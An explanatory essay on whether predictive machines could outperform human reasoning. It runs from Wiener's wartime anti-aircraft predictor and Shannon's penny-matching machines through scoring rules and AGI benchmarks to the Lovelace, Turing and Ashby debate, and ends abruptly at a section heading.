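# Could predictive machines come to outperform human reasoning, and what would "ahead of the human" mean?

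## What is a predictive machine, and where did the question come from?

A predictive machine is a device or program that takes a record of past observations and produces a statement about something not yet observed, such as where an aircraft will be in twenty seconds, which of two buttons a player will press, or which word comes next in a sentence. "Predictor" is a wider term for any rule, device or person that does this, including a weather forecaster, a formula or a language model.

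Engineers began to build predictive machines in earnest in the 1940s. Their work was part of a field that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. People have asked ever since whether the machines could come to judge better than their makers, meaning to form better conclusions from incomplete evidence. Wiener later published warnings on the subject. The first machines are a good place to start because they are simple enough to check by hand.

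Wiener used the word "prediction" in a narrow sense. He thought of any message as a series of measurable events over time, and *The Cybernetic Prediction* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2021) quotes his definition that the prediction of its future is "done by some sort of operator on its past". An operator here is a fixed calculation that takes the series so far and estimates a later value, without requiring an explanation of why the series behaves as it does.

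### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German aircraft bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He ended up working on anti-aircraft fire. A heavy shell needs about twenty seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gun has to aim at where the aircraft will be. The simplest method multiplies the aircraft's velocity by the shell's time of flight and adds the result to the aircraft's present position. *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942), his final report on the project, pointed out that this is exact only for a perfectly straight course and a perfect instrument. In practice, pilots wander, the air is bumpy, and the crews tracking the aircraft make errors.

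Wiener first tried circuits that approximated pure anticipation. They predicted well while the aircraft flew straight but overshot enormously when it turned onto a new straight path. More stable circuits overshot less but also anticipated less. He concluded that prediction is a compromise between accuracy and stability, and that to find the best compromise he needed a single number to measure a method's error.

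Wiener measured prediction error by the mean squared distance between the predicted and actual positions of the aircraft. Counting hits was the more obvious measure, but hit counts are awkward to handle with calculus. He acknowledged that his measure had faults. A burst 100 yards from the aircraft is as useless as one a mile away, yet the squared error of the second is about 300 times as large. A method also scores better if it cuts its error from 20 yards to 15, although a burst at either distance would destroy the aircraft.

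With the measure fixed, the problem becomes one of choosing weights. Let x(t) be the aircraft's position along one axis at second t. The forecast for twenty seconds later is a weighted sum of the last eleven readings:

forecast of x(t+20) = w₀·x(t) + w₁·x(t−1) + … + w₁₀·x(t−10)

The best weights are those that make the average of (x(t+20) − forecast)² as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives eleven linear equations in eleven unknowns:

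w₀·R(j) + w₁·R(j−1) + … + w₁₀·R(j−10) = R(20+j), for j = 0, 1, …, 10

R(n) is the autocorrelation, the average product of two readings n seconds apart (the sign of n makes no difference). These averages are the only facts about the aircraft that the calculation uses. In the simpler case of one reading instead of eleven, if R(20) is 0.6 times R(0), the best forecast for 20 seconds ahead is 0.6 times the present deviation from the average. The average squared error is then 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, of what it would be with no reading. Wiener's computation used second-to-second changes in position, and he first filtered out the fast fluctuations, which he attributed to tracking errors, but the principle is the same. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out a similar method somewhat earlier, but Wiener learned of it only when his own was well under way.

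The method assumes that the pilot's averages stay constant, so that the autocorrelations of one stretch of flight resemble those of the next. Wiener called this a question of fact that mathematics could not settle. In practice the method fitted a pilot who is trying to fly straight and fails in regular ways. Wiener thought prediction was not worth attempting against deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more. Najafi and Galison (2003), in an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describe how the method treats pilot and plane as one self-correcting mechanism, a black box, so that it makes no difference to the calculation whether a sideways rocking comes from the man, the airframe or the wind.

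Julian Bigelow, the engineer on the project, built a laboratory stand-in for the pilot. A clockwork light moved across a wall, and a person tried to follow it with a second light. Bigelow deliberately made the task too hard. The control set the second light's speed instead of its position, as a person would expect, and an attachment falsified the feel of the handle. The person's errors were regular enough that a circuit tuned on earlier runs could anticipate a good part of them. According to Najafi and Galison, the officials who saw the device found its forecasts uncanny, though it predicted only a couple of seconds ahead.

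Wiener tested his statistical method's twenty-second forecasts on two recorded flights from Camp Davis in North Carolina, courses 303 and 304. He compared it with a "memory-point" method that needs no statistics. This method draws a straight line from the aircraft's position ten seconds ago to its position now, and extends the line by twenty seconds. An error under 40 yards counted as a hit. On course 303, from which Wiener had computed his weights, the statistical forecast was closer 90 times out of 134, but it scored only 43 hits against the straight line's 41. On course 304, with the weights carried over from 303, the straight line scored 53 hits against 48. The statistical method had the smaller mean squared error on both flights, but the straight line had more hits in total, a mismatch between the measure and the aim that Wiener had already worried about in theory.

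Wiener tried again in January 1943, using statistics to correct the sideways error of a straight-line method. This scored 72 hits over the two flights, against 77 for a plain straight-line method with a ten-second memory. A difference this small on two flights can't rank the methods, and Wiener thought a designer would need dozens and probably hundreds of recorded courses. The tests do rule out a large gain. He also found that he could easily tune a method to do slightly better on either flight alone, but not on both at once, a problem now called overfitting.

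Nobody put the predictor into service, which Rindzevičiūtė attributes to technology that lagged behind the mathematics. Wiener instead thought the main cause was that an aircraft has a considerable chance of changing its flight pattern while the shell is in the air, and its past track does not show that change. He also wrote that existing equipment already came much closer than he had expected to the best that any imaginable apparatus could do.

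None of these tests compared a machine's forecast with a person's. The closest thing is a remark in the January letter, where Wiener advised against a device that let its operator choose the memory point during the flight. He thought it gave the operator too much freedom of judgement in practice, but he offered no figures to support this.

### Two machines that guessed what people would do

At Bell Laboratories in the 1950s, two engineers built machines to predict opponents who, unlike the pilot in Wiener's calculations, were trying to defeat the prediction. One of them, David Hagelbarger, explained in the abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) that a computer that adjusts itself to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry, which serves large numbers of people whose needs keep changing. As a first step, he built a relay machine that played penny-matching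 against people.

In penny-matching, two players each secretly choose heads or tails, then show their choices. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Hagelbarger's machine played to match, so each of its moves was a prediction of its opponent's move.

Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, quote SEER's rules from the 1956 paper. The machine sorts each point in the game into one of eight states using three yes-or-no facts: whether it won the play before last, whether it then played the same or differently, and whether it won the last play. For each state, it stores a counter and a record of whether it won its last two plays in that state. The counter runs from −3 to +3. After each play in that state, it goes up by one if "same" would have won and down by one if "different" would have won.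 The limits help the machine adjust when an opponent's habits change. If the machine lost both of its last two plays in that state, it plays at random with equal odds; if it won one, it follows the counter with odds of three to one; and if it won both, it always follows the counter.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and Hagelbarger's colleague, built a smaller machine with about half as many relays. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints the rules from his 1953 memo. Shannon also used eight states, but he defined them from the opponent's side. Each state records whether the player won or lost, whether he then played the same or differently, and whether he won or lost after that. For each state, the machine stores only what the player did next on the last two occasions. If he did the same thing both times, the machine predicts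 that he will do it again. Otherwise it plays at random.

For example, suppose that in a short game the player keeps his choice after a win and changes it after a loss, a habit many people would find natural. In the table, W and L stand for the player's wins and losses, and S and D for "same" and "different". WSL means that he won, played the same and lost.

| Play | State before the play | Stored for that state | Machine | Player | Result for player |
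|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | nothing | tails (random) | heads | W |
| 2 | none yet | nothing | heads (random) | heads | L |
| 3 | WSL | nothing | heads (random) | tails | W |
| 4 | LDW | nothing | tails (random) | tails | L |
| 5 | WSL | D | tails (random) | heads | W |
| 6 | LDW | S | heads (random) | heads | L |
| 7 | WSL | D, D | tails (predicted) | tails | L |
| 8 | LDL | nothing | tails (random) | heads | W |
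| 9 | LDW | S, S | heads (predicted) | heads | L |
| 10 | WSL | D, D | tails (predicted) | tails | L |

At play 7 the player has just won, repeated his choice and lost. Both earlier times this happened he switched next, so the machine correctly predicts a switch from heads to tails. All three of its predictions match the player's choices, compared with three of its seven random moves. The machine stores only sixteen small facts, two for each of eight states, and no general description of the player's habit. Four of those states never arise with this player.

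Real opponents are less regular than this one. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports Hagelbarger's tally for SEER as 5,218 wins in 9,795 plays, or 53.3 percent. The margin is small, but luck is not a plausible explanation, because a machine that tossed a coin would have to finish about six and a half standard deviations above its average number of wins to do as well.

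The two engineers connected their machines through a third one, an umpire, and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, with ten games of 200 plays each. Shannon's machine won all ten, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average, although SEER was ahead in three of them after 50 plays, when neither memory held much yet. A likely reason SEER lost is that it always follows its counter when it has been winning, and another machine can learn to predict a fixed rule. Both machines lost to a program by Breazu and colleagues that has no fixed set of states. It searches the whole game so far for the longest earlier stretch that looks like the most recent plays, and predicts that the same play will follow.

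Tian and colleagues tested a more elaborate program on people. It models a player as reasoning to some depth. A player at the lowest level expects the opponent to repeat his last choice, a player one level up expects an opponent who thinks that way, and so on. After every round, the program updates its probabilities for the person's current level and for how that level shifts after a win or a loss. Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random. They faced the two programs in random order and did not know that they differed. The learning program beat 27 of the 30 volunteers, while the random one came out about even.

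The even result against the random program follows from the arithmetic of the game, and the same arithmetic limits every machine described so far. Take a player who tosses a fair coin for each choice, and let the machine play heads with probability q, where q may depend in any way at all on the history of the game. The machine matches with probability

q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

The q cancels out, so more memory, a better theory of the opponent or unlimited computing power wouldn't help, since they would change only q. The coin-tosser can't gain an edge either. Game theorists call random play by both sides the equilibrium of the game because neither side can do better by departing from it.

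A machine wins at penny-matching because its opponents are predictable, and its winning rate sets a minimum for how predictable they are. SEER's rate of 53.3 percent means that people's choices contained at least that much regularity, and perhaps much more than its eight counters could record. According to Bailey, who wrote a web version of the game, Shannon held that people are a poor source of random behaviour, and the machines' results support this. The results don't establish any wider superiority. A person who chooses by tossing a coin can hold any of the machines to a draw, and one who knows the stored rules can do better by working out what the machine will play whenever it isn't choosing at random. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) relays the writer William Poundstone's claim that Shannon was the only person who managed to beat his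 machine.

### From fixed states to trained networks

Shannon and Hagelbarger chose their eight states by hand, and the machines could learn only what those states could express. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, loosened this restriction. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. After a wrong answer, the training rule adjusts the weights to move the sum a little towards the right answer. Wiener's forecast is also a weighted sum, but the perceptron finds its weights by correcting one error after another, without first computing all the averages.

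A perceptron can play penny-matching if its inputs are the last few plays. *Competing neural networks* describes two networks that play each other using the perceptron's learning rule. It notes that because the networks follow deterministic rules, they can't be expected to arrive at the best strategy, which is to play at random.

Researchers in the Soviet Union tried the new methods on forecasting. Vaarmann (1966), in *Computer Modelling of the Algorithm of One Type of Perceptron*, used a perceptron to predict the outcome of a repeating process. The perceptron compares each new case with an average of the few stored cases most like it. In the same year, a United States government translation service issued an English version of *Cybernetic Predicting Devices* (1966), a book by Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Kiev. Ivakhnenko's lasting contribution was a way to build networks in layers.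 Each layer consists of many small formulas that combine two inputs. The method keeps the formulas that predict best on data held back from the fitting, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The data therefore determine much of the network's structure as well as its weights.

Most modern networks keep a fixed layout and adjust only the weights, of which there may be many billions. From here on, "predictive network" means a network of adjustable weights trained to reduce its prediction error on examples. Training repeats a cycle in which the network makes a prediction, a formula scores the error, calculus gives the direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and every weight moves a small step that way.

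Language models are networks that predict text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This training task is called next-token prediction. After "The shell missed the", a network might give 0.30 to "target", 0.10 to "aircraft", 0.05 to "plane" and spread the rest over thousands of others. The right answer is the token that comes next in the original text, so nobody has to label the data, and every token of every document can be a training example. To write, a program samples a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

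Predicting text is possible because language is far from random. Shannon had argued in the 1940s that written English is redundant, meaning that it uses more symbols than the message needs, so the preceding text partly determines what comes next. In a game with two choices, a machine can wait for the same situation to recur and look up what followed. This method fails for text because almost any twenty-word passage is new. A trained network can still make predictions because it represents passages with similar uses by similar numbers, so what it learned from one passage carries over to others that weren't in its training data.

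### Scoring a probability

Each of SEER's predictions either matched or did not, but a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day. Comparing forecasters who give probabilities, whether human or machine, therefore requires a way to score those probabilities.

The Brier score is Wiener's mean squared error applied to probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25, so a competent forecaster should score below that.

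Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 for an outcome given 80 percent and 2.30 for an outcome given 10 percent. Language models train on this score. In the example above, if the next token is "aircraft", the loss is 2.30, and training adjusts the network's weights to give "aircraft" a higher probability after similar text. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a Brier score of 1 on that question, but an infinite log loss.

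Both scores reward honest forecasts. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p, and the same holds for log loss. Shading a forecast towards caution or exaggeration therefore makes the expected score worse.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it with little skill. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains at those rates. She is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.09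 because she distinguishes days when rain is likely from days when it is not.

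## What could "ahead of the human" mean?

Brier scores show which of two forecasters was more accurate on the questions they both answered. People who call a machine "ahead of the human" usually mean more than that. The phrase covers at least six claims, and one can be true of a machine while another is false.

### Six claims and how to test them

The narrowest claim is that the machine is more accurate than a person given the same information. To test this, both must answer the same questions at the same time, using the same documents, and have their scores compared. If the machine forecasts a day later, it may have the advantage of that day's news. The test may also need many questions to detect a small lead. Suppose forecasts are scored by squared error, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. A true average lead of 0.02 would then take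 about 900 independent questions to be two standard errors above zero, since the standard error would be 0.3/√900, or 0.01.

A machine may instead be faster or cheaper at equal accuracy. A tester can measure this by fixing a level of accuracy and comparing the hours or money each side needs to reach it. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, is most impressed by the machines' speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he reckons that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A machine's cost advantage can also grow without any gain in accuracy. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued for six years, a machine that only matched a person's accuracy would become about 4,000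 times cheaper to run.

Being ahead of the human could also mean being competent in more subjects, which needs a different test. The tester lists the subjects and sets a pass mark, then counts how many subjects the machine and the human each pass. Shannon's penny-matching machine, for example, would pass in one. The tester has to write the list before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose subjects that make either side win.

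A predictor can also be ahead by staying accurate further into the future. To test this, a tester can group forecasts by how far ahead they look and find the point at which the human and the machine each do no better than the long-run frequency. The "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures for AI systems is different. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates each task by how long it takes skilled professionals, using more than 800 timed human attempts, and finds that AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. This measures how much work a system can complete, and a system that can finish a day's programming may still be poor at forecasting events a year ahead.

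Penny-matching already tests whether a machine can predict its human opponent. If the machine wins clearly more than half of a long series, as SEER did, that shows only that it is ahead of the people it played.

The last claim is that the machine is better at choosing what to do. To test this, the tester has both sides act in the same kind of case and adds up the results, so someone must first decide what each result is worth. Accurate predictions alone aren't enough. If carrying an umbrella is a small nuisance and a soaking ruins the day, a person who always carries one does better than an accurate forecaster who leaves it at home whenever rain is less likely than not. *TasteVal* (2026) attempts this kind of test for scientific research. Its human experts get the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the AI systems, but must design their experiments and interpret the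 results without AI help. Because both sides have the same help with coding, the test mostly compares their choice of experiments.

De Neufville's account shows how one of these claims can be true without the others. He thinks AI forecasters are now close to skilled people in accuracy and far ahead in speed, but generally worse in judgement, by which he means the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives similarly uneven estimates of eight capabilities in several AI systems. Factual memory and language are among the strongest, and planning is among the weakest. The estimates rank a system's capabilities against one another, not against people's.

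Results this mixed need a rule for combining them into an overall verdict. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses a strict rule, under which a machine is superhuman only if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and experts never judge its play to be below average. Most comparisons use the laxer rule of averaging the results, which lets good ones make up for bad ones.

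### An average lead and a costly miss

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, give probabilities for the same ten events, seven of which happen. A gives each event 0.7. B gives 0.9 to six of the events that happen and 0.1 to the other four, one of which also happens.

| Number of events | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | happened | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
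| 1 | happened | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | did not happen | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A's squared errors add up to 2.10 and B's to 0.90, so their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, and B is well ahead. But suppose the one event that B missed was a bank failure that matters ten times as much as each of the others. With a total weight of 19, A's score becomes (2.01 + 10 × 0.09)/19, or about 0.15, and B's becomes (0.09 + 10 × 0.81)/19, or about 0.43. B loses its lead once the bank failure counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as each of the other events. A forecaster, whether human or machine, can therefore be ahead on average but behind on the events that matter most.

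The tester has to set a question's extra weight in advance and apply it whatever the outcome. If a bank failure counts ten times as much only when it happens, the score no longer rewards honest forecasts. When the true chance of failure is 10 percent, the expected penalty for forecasting a probability q is 10 × 0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q². This is smallest when q is about 0.53, so the forecaster does best by reporting a chance of about 53 percent instead of 10 percent.

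Real systems have weak spots of this sort. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as uneven across tasks, with high error in some areas that users find hard to identify in advance. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same. Someone who knew where the weak spots were could give those tasks to a person, but an average score doesn't show where they are.

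### Which humans?

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to use or how to combine the results. This is a good reason to distrust the term on its own, but a weaker objection to a comparison that specifies the people, tasks and tools. Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of people matters.

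If luck plays no part, a machine that is better than 90 percent of the experts in a field beats a randomly chosen expert nine times out of ten. It beats the better of two such experts 81 percent of the time (0.9²), the best of ten 35 percent of the time, and the best of a hundred about once in 38,000 tries. TasteVal's expert baseline was the best attempt at each task by at least two people from a group of 24 experienced researchers, so its bar is higher than the average expert's performance. Other evaluations may set the baseline differently, or use too few people for a stable one. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part and their qualifications.

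Teams are harder to beat than their members. Suppose Ann gives an event a 90 percent chance, Ben gives it 50 percent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. If they pool their forecasts and say 70 percent, the error is only 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of their two forecasts, and the rule is general:

average error of the members = error of the pooled forecast + variance of the members' forecasts

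Since a variance can't be negative, the pooled forecast's error is never larger than the members' average error. A machine that forecasts 67 percent has an error of about 0.11, which puts it ahead of Ben and the average member but behind Ann and the team.

The hardest human to beat may be one who can also consult the machine. In principle she can copy its forecast whenever she has nothing to add, so the machine alone beats her only if overriding it makes her forecasts worse. Evaluators disagree about which tools to allow. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want people to have the same tools as the AI systems in the test. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver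 who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

The comparison also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in theory match any machine by first building a better one and using that. To rule this out, they limit the people to the technology of 2010. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology. They use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, so a machine could qualify as AGI and still be very far from superintelligence.

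Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would measure AI by how quickly it learns new tasks instead of comparing it with humans. They argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is better at chess than almost anyone, is good only by human standards, because a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each. Their proposal still includes a human comparison, though, since they define the intelligence they want as one that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do.

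### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, though it isn't necessarily faster.

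Speed is the easiest form to test, since it means being faster at equal accuracy. The collective form raises the same issue as human teams, which is whether the members' forecasts differ. Genewein and colleagues list perfect copying among the advantages of digital minds, and a thousand copies can certainly get through more work than one. But if every copy gives the same forecast, the variance in the formula above is zero and pooling the forecasts doesn't improve accuracy.

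Quality is harder to define. A patient person could in principle carry out the steps of any program with pencil and paper, so "beyond people" has to mean beyond them within some limit of time and memory, which the tester has to specify. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence* defines such a system as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", but gives no test for this. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues more broadly that Bostrom says too little about what intelligence is. His three forms describe where a large advantage might come from, but they don't provide a way to measure a small one or treat calibration and the choice of goals separately.

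### Levels of AGI and its successors

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to make "human-level" measurable with a grid that rates a system's performance on one axis and its generality on the other. Above the lowest level, performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. The example systems on the grid are placed according to the team's own approximate ratings from September 2023.

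| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | none |
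| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure) | none |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT was rated Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging overall. Those ratings are now out of date. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues described current models as already superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI.

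Morris and colleagues acknowledged the main gap in their grid, which is that they did not specify which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the grid only partial marks for testability because the grid sets requirements for future tests without supplying one to run. The generality axis is also coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality for AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) because the grid offered only "narrow" and "general".

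Two later schemes come closer to an actual test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. It divides cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each, so that 100 means AGI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper concluded that the AI systems of the time were narrower than well-educated people overall and "far smarter on some specific tasks". The total doesn't reflect that superiority, because no area is worth more than 10 points. A system that couldn't store memories would score 90 whether it just matched an educated adult in the other nine areas or far surpassed every human in them.

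Burnell and colleagues, whose co-authors include Morris, propose testing ten faculties, including attention, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each instead of a single total. Their human sample is representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 comparison was with skilled adults. On specialised work, this change would make the standard much easier to meet, since the median adult can't read a chest X-ray or draft a contract. They also think that speed and a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, need to be measured separately. The test is still only a plan, and they found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

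Neither the grid nor its successors directly measure whether a system forecasts further ahead or makes better decisions. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, with six levels from no AI to an AI that acts as an independent agent. They stress that a capable system need not be given as much autonomy as it could handle.

### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, is mainly about the choice of action. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information. They use "judgement" more narrowly than most people do, to mean working out what each possible result of an action is worth.

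Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. Suppose a machine predicts a 10 percent chance of fraud, and the bank values an approved honest payment at +1, an approved fraud at −100 and a refused fraud at 0. Approval is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 on average. If annoying an honest customer costs the bank 5, refusal is worth 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, so the bank should refuse. If that customer is likely to leave and the cost is 20, refusal is worth −18, so it should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision changes because the bank judges the cost of refusing an honest customer differently.

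Agrawal and colleagues' model makes the dependence exact. A safe action always pays S. A risky one pays either a high amount R or a low amount r, depending on which of two states the world is in. The first state has probability μ. Before exercising judgement, the decision maker knows only that in either state the risky action has a chance v of being the one that pays R. Its expected value is

μ(vR + (1 − v)r) + (1 − μ)(vR + (1 − v)r) = vR + (1 − v)r

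The μ cancels out, so even a perfect prediction of the state would not change the choice. If R = 10, S = 6, r = 0, and v and μ are both one half, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decision maker plays safe and gets 6. If judgement reveals that the risky action pays 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, it is still worth only 5 without a prediction, and the safe choice is still better. In this case, the decision maker needs both judgement and prediction to do better than 6. With a perfect prediction, they get 10 from the risky action in the first state and 6 from the safe one in the second, for an average of 8.

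If only people could judge, a machine could lead in prediction indefinitely and still need a person to choose. Agrawal and colleagues assumed this because, they argued, AI had no way to work out what people value beyond some rudimentary experiments in closed settings. One objection is that machines now recommend and act, as Agrawal and colleagues noted self-driving cars already did. In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed fully autonomous AI assistants as a future development, but by 2026 Genewein and colleagues cited a system that found security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for nearly a thousand of them.

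A machine that acts doesn't by itself refute the division between prediction and judgement, since an engineer may have written the payoffs into it. A language model that advises someone on whether to take a job is a harder case, because nobody has given it the payoffs. It may be predicting what people in that position tend to value. If so, part of judgement has become a prediction problem, and a tester can compare the model's ranking of the options with the one the person reaches after thinking it over. That comparison can show whether the machine can predict the person's values, but not whether the machine's values are better, because when two well-informed people disagree about how much an annoyed customer matters, no later event proves one of them right.

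When people leave a decision to a machine, the machine isn't necessarily better at making it. In an earlier model, from *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

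## Can a machine exceed the people who designed it?

A common objection is that a machine can't be ahead of its designer, because everything it does comes from instructions the designer gave it. Ada Lovelace raised this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

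The argument that a machine can do nothing its programmer couldn't rests on two premises: a machine does only what its program determines, and a person wrote the program. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if someone who writes instructions also knows, or could work out, everything they lead to.

### Turing's replies to Lovelace

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He traced the objection to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A schoolchild can know what a prime number is without knowing that the ten-thousandth one is 104,729. The child can write a short program that finds it, but would need weeks to find it by hand.

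Surprise alone is weak evidence, since a faulty clock can surprise its maker. Turing went further when he suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it, so that its adult abilities would depend on its education as well as its construction. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. He also compared minds to piles of uranium. When a neutron enters a small pile, the disturbance it causes dies away, much as most people given one idea produce less than one in return. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows. Turing asked whether a machine could be like the large pile, and admitted he had no convincing argument that it could.

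Lovelace's view still has defenders. In an essay for The American Scholar, Halpern argues that a computer is valuable because it can't think, since it lets people think and stores their thoughts in a form that can be run. This fairly describes the prime-number program, but running the child's stored thought still produced a number the child had never thought of.

### Ashby's chess player

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked a stricter version of the question in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* A machine might win simply by calculating further ahead than its designer, so Ashby limited his machine to three moves ahead, the same as its designer. The game is usually still undecided at that point, so a player needs criteria for judging which positions are promising, such as the number of pieces left or the safety of the king. Ashby asked whether the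 machine could form better criteria than its designer's. The criteria are a predictor, since they turn a position into a forecast of who will win.

Ashby argued that a machine could exceed its designer through random variation and selection. A random source proposes a change to the criteria, and the machine plays some games with the changed version. It keeps the change if it wins more often, and otherwise drops it and tries another. The designer has to specify what counts as winning and how to compare two sets of criteria, but doesn't need to know which criteria are good. Darwinian evolution produced eyes in much the same way, without a designer who understood optics.

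This kind of selection can be slow. Suppose the machine wins 50 percent of its games against some opponent with the old criteria and would win 55 percent with the new ones. It needs about 800 games with each set before the expected difference is twice its standard error. With fewer games, it will often keep a bad change or drop a good one.

*Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of Ashby's papers, relates his question to the argument from design, a traditional argument for the existence of God based on the premise that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. According to the collection's introduction, a learning machine has a second designer, the environment that sends it information. Lovelace's argument therefore has a gap. A person may have written every line of the chess program, but the criteria it ends up with also depend on the results of its games,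 which that person didn't write.

### An amplifier for intelligence

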